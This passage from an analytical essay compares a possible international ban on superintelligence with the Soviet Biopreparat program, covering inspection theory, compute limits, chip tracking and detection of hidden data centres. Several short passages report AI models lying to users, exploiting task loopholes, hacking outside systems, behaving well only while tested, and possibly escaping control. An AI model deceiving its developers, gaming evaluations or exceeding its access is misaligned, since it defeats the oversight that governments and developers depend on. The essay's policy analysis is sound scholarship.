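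Sincere restraint may not reassure a suspicious rival. Soviet officials doubted that Nixon had really closed the American program. In September 2026, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI all called on AI companies to slow down, and Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned in reply that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). A Chinese state newspaper called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic. Chinese officials may have taken the appeal more seriously in private, but Amodei had given them reason to be suspicious by combining a call for restraint with an argument for keeping China behind.

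The Soviet evidence for this parallel is weak, however, because suspicion of the United States probably did not cause the violation. Suspicion could do more harm with superintelligence. A Soviet general who believed the Americans had anthrax weapons still had nuclear weapons to deter them, but a government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence might think it had only months to respond.

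Washington and Beijing also know much more about each other's AI than Moscow knew about American biology. Companies sell their best models to the public, and Chinese developers release many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Each side would therefore start a ban fairly well informed, but the ban would end the flow of new models. After a few years, neither side could tell from the lack of releases whether the other had stopped or continued in secret.

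### What agencies might not tell their leaders

The calculation so far treats the government as a single decision-maker with its own value for q. In practice, a leader would get that number from the agency running the project. If the managers privately thought the chance of escape was 10% but reported 5%, the leader would value the project at 20 instead of −30. The Soviet Defence Ministry had that kind of control over what Gorbachev heard about biological weapons.

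Democracies have had similar failures. The Pentagon, for example, kept its germ factory secret from the White House. Reporters eventually uncovered the factory, but a superintelligence project could do irreversible damage before reporters found it.

Warnings can also reach leaders and have no effect. Basu recounts a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives had reason to hope the warnings were wrong, as the leaders of a secret government project would.

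An AI system could mislead its developers into thinking it is safe, which the anthrax bacterium could not do to the scientists at Stepnogorsk. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If a more capable system behaved well only while its developers were testing it, the managers could report a low q in good faith.

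The parallel with Soviet agencies is weaker when it comes to personal risk. A Soviet general who misled Gorbachev about anthrax risked little and might gain money and promotion, but someone who misled a president about superintelligence would be risking their own life and their family's. Deliberate lies about the risk should therefore be rarer than Soviet lies about weapons, at least from people who believed the danger was real. Managers who had convinced themselves that the risk was low would be a more likely problem, and harder for a leader to detect, because they would believe what they said.

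Leaders could protect themselves by asking people outside the project, a chance that Gorbachev apparently did not take when Bush and Thatcher confronted him.

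## How hard a secret superintelligence project would be to hide

A government thinking of cheating on a superintelligence ban would have to guess its chance of being caught in time. That chance depends on what rivals can see from outside the country and how much the government lets their inspectors see inside it. Governments that obey the ban also have reasons to keep inspectors out, so a refusal is hard to interpret.

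### Why governments turn inspectors away

Rival governments rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though they could save a great deal of money and each could prove it was complying by letting the other inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection is the obstacle, because an inspector who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

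Their argument rests on a mathematical model in which one state may secretly arm while another watches it. Leaving out the discount the model applies to future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that the cheat gets its weapon before the watching state can react, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for good behaviour and withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being punished, and k is what it gives up by trying. The left-hand side is the expected loss, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

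Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 10%, G is 100 and k is 2, so the temptation is 8.

| Kind of monitoring | Chance of noticing (τ) | Reward available (S) | Expected loss from cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 20 | 5.6 | No |
| Inspectors who learn nothing else | 90% | 20 | 18.2 | Yes |
| Inspectors who also learn military secrets | 90% | 5 | 4.6 | No |

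In the last row, what the inspectors learn would be worth 15 to their own government in a war. That government now needs 15 more from the agreement to prefer peace, which leaves less to reward the state it is inspecting. (This simplifies how the model handles inspection.)

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements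 were limited to weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

The Soviet Union and Iraq both obstructed inspectors, but the Soviet Union had an enormous illegal program and Iraq did not have the weapons it was suspected of hiding. A great power that kept inspectors out of its data centres might be protecting ordinary military secrets rather than a superintelligence project.

The theory also assumes that a state can always prove its compliance by granting enough access. That assumption is less convincing for biology, since even the 1991 visits to Biopreparat produced no conclusive evidence.

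### Two things that make a technology hard to control

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, developed a theory of why this trade-off is worse for some technologies, which Daley (2026) applies to AI in *Proving the Negative*. Their theory uses two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and when it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and when it is high, close inspection will reveal many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

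Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Several changed category as they developed, so the ratings cover 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970 | 16 cases, including warships and artillery |
| Military use hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear technology | 5 cases, including modern biotechnology and cyber weapons |

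Nuclear technology shows why the second measure matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Governments have therefore tolerated nuclear inspections. Biotechnology was in the same category until the 1950s. After molecular biology spread through medicine and industry, biotechnology moved into the category where governments have hardly ever agreed on limits.

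The BWC is the exception in that group. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because its verification is so poor. That is a little convenient, since they would also have counted the absence of a treaty as support. Five cases is also a small sample. But the mechanism they describe did operate in the 1990s, when Pfizer resisted the Russian inspectors because it feared for its trade secrets.

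They expect agreements on military AI to fail for the same reasons. Their prediction is about the software in weapons, whereas a superintelligence ban would mainly need to control training runs, the huge computations that produce new AI models. Daley places the hardware for these somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A large run needs thousands of advanced chips, along with buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, all of which are easier to detect than bacteria. But the same chips can serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

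The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on what companies announce about their data centres. Satellite images can correct those announcements, but they can't show what the chips inside are calculating. Epoch AI, a research group that maps these sites, says even a perfect analysis of a data centre could leave it "in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. AI training is therefore much better than biology on the first measure if the aim is to find the equipment, but only slightly better if the aim is to learn what the equipment is for.

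### A ban that counts calculations

The proposal by Scher and colleagues partly avoids the question of purpose by defining forbidden training runs in terms of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Their draft agreement would ban any run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

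The draft sets these limits below what companies have already done because nobody knows how much training would make a system dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under these limits, a government also couldn't excuse a forbidden run by saying it was for medicine, unless the agreement's technical body had approved an exception, whereas a Biopreparat director could always claim that his fermenters were for vaccines.

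The draft would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register groups above that threshold, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off.

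Tracking new chips is realistic because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Biopreparat never depended on suppliers this scarce, because it could grow its raw material from a small sample with equipment common in the drug industry.

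The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, improve AI chips or undermine the checks. Its authors concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. Governments would interview researchers who used to work on the banned subjects, track where they are employed, and place auditors in some organisations. The small number of researchers makes this more practical, as the authors estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

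Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and contracts requiring them to keep quiet would be void. Other countries would offer asylum to them and their families. Biopreparat's scientists had no such promise, and Pasechnik defected without his wife. But asylum would help most in countries that people are already free to leave, and a government running a secret project would have strong reason to stop its staff from travelling.

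Under the draft, a government could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The draft should have avoided this weakness, since the Soviet Union could likewise veto a BWC investigation of itself in the Security Council. The veto would not stop routine monitoring of declared sites or either country's spying on the other, but it would let a cheating superpower keep inspectors out of a secret site.

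### How small a site investigators could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten describe enforcement as keeping declared data centres within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

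If nobody is trying to hide them, investigators can probably find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a government is trying to hide a site, nobody can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

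The next table shows how long a site of each size would need for a forbidden training run. The times assume the chip speed that Scher and colleagues use. The last column is for a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold at which two of the other proposals would ban training.

| Size of site, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
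| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

A site that investigators might miss could exceed the stricter training limit in about a day. This would matter less if superintelligence needs far more training than that limit allows, and it may well. Training with 10^27 FLOP would take either a large site that is hard to hide or a smaller one that has to stay hidden for years.

Records of chip sales put a rough upper limit on the size of a secret project. One count includes 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for a project ten times the size of the largest site in the table. The limit will be most useful if governments start tracking chips before many more are sold.

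Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s running day and night, with their cooling, use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Utilities have found loads like this before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 H100s would. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded. Parshall estimates that finding part of a hidden network in the United States would in many scenarios take about as many physical inspections as the country's workplace safety agency carries out, roughly 30,000 a year.

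This would help a government catch private cheats on its own territory, the case Parshall mainly has in mind. It would help much less against a government that is itself cheating, because that government can control the utility and its records. The KGB took the hospital files after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and a state hiding a data centre could do the same with electricity bills. Foreign governments would then have to rely on satellites and what people told them.

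Parshall wants inspectors to be able to discover a covert project within two years. He bases this limit on how long a training run can last before a later one, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. He assumes that under a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, chips would become 6% better value, training 50% more efficient and spending 3% higher each year. Together these give a growth rate of about 0.49 a year, and dividing one by that rate gives about two years. The calculation doesn't show how long a project would stay hidden.

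### Why the signal gets weaker

Counting calculations works only while training a dangerous system takes a lot of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it.

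The research ban is meant to slow this progress. If it held progress to the 50% a year that Parshall assumes, the same change would take about eleven years. Sudden advances could shorten either period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

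The BWC's test never needs updating, but it depends on the purpose of the work, which inspectors can't measure. A limit on training compute would have to be revised repeatedly, but inspectors can measure compute, at least in a declared data centre.

Training is also no longer the only way to improve a system. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question. Scher and colleagues admit that checking that nobody is training a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. In August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agreement that leaves them running would now have a larger gap.

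### When better monitoring is better spying

Daley argues that better technology may not solve these problems, because it could make governments less willing to be monitored. A program that can detect a forbidden training run in a data centre's records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. Governments would also have to worry about what more powerful AI might later extract from records they hand over today.

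This could become a vicious circle. If a government restricts access because it fears spying, its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more intrusive checks, which make the fear of spying worse. The rules for visiting Soviet and Western laboratories in the 1990s developed in a similar way. Concern about protecting trade and military secrets led to narrower access, which settled fewer doubts.

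Daley's example is the 1963 attempt to ban nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the superpowers discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

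As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets that state check what the equipment records. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

The vicious circle might be weaker under a strict ban. Daley considers an agreement in which both countries keep developing AI and declare their largest training runs, so they have many current secrets to protect. An inspector who only has to confirm that chips are switched off learns much less. Scher and colleagues give up some of this advantage by letting data centres keep running existing models, since inspectors then need to know what the working chips are doing. They have good reason to allow this, because people want those services and a harsher ban would be harder to pass.

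Daley also assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. He says a leading country that thinks superintelligence would give it lasting dominance has little reason to accept monitoring. This is a more serious objection to verifying a superintelligence ban than any technical one, and better sensors wouldn't resolve it.

### Compared with Biopreparat

| | Biopreparat | A secret superintelligence project |
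|---|---|---|
| Physical signs | Fermenters and laboratories like those of the drug industry | Probably tens of thousands of scarce chips and a large power supply |
| Informed people | Perhaps 214 cleared to know, among 30,000 staff | Perhaps a few hundred researchers, plus some builders and suppliers |
| Time from cheating to harm | Twenty years with no confirmed attack | Possibly months after training begins |
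| Value of late detection | Considerable, because the weapons were still in storage | Small, if someone has already trained and copied the system |

Physical signs would give investigators an advantage. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellites photographed Biopreparat's factories, but those could pass for civilian plants. An undeclared data centre of this size would be suspicious in itself, because an honest government would have had to register it. This advantage would shrink if the project were hidden inside a declared site or needed far fewer chips.

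A secret superintelligence project might need so few people that years would pass before anyone defected. DeepSeek listed 199 authors for its V3 model, and the head of an Amazon research laboratory has said there are fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a leading model. If people defected at the rate they did from Biopreparat, a group of 200 would have its first defection after about 16 years on average, though this estimate is extremely uncertain. AI researchers may be quicker to speak up, since many already give public warnings. But a secret project would need fewer people as AI did more of the research.

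Spies, whistleblowers and interviews would still be among the best sources, as they were in the Soviet case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could be using these methods in under a year. Electricians, chip dealers and cooling engineers would also know about parts of the project, even if they didn't know what the system was for.

The most important factor is how long the project has to stay hidden. If other countries had a 10% chance each year of discovering a secret program, they would have an 83% chance of finding it over the 17 years between the signing of the BWC and Pasechnik's defection, but only a 19% chance over a two-year AI project. To have an 83% chance within two years, they would need a 59% chance each year. A superintelligence project could therefore be several times easier to detect in any given year than Biopreparat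 and still be less likely to be found before it finished.

Pasechnik's information came very late but was still useful, because the Soviet Union had not used its weapons and the United States and Britain could press it to give them up. Stored anthrax does no harm until somebody orders an attack, but a superintelligence might act by itself, or help its owners act, soon after training. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants checks that work during training and penalties that governments have agreed on in advance.
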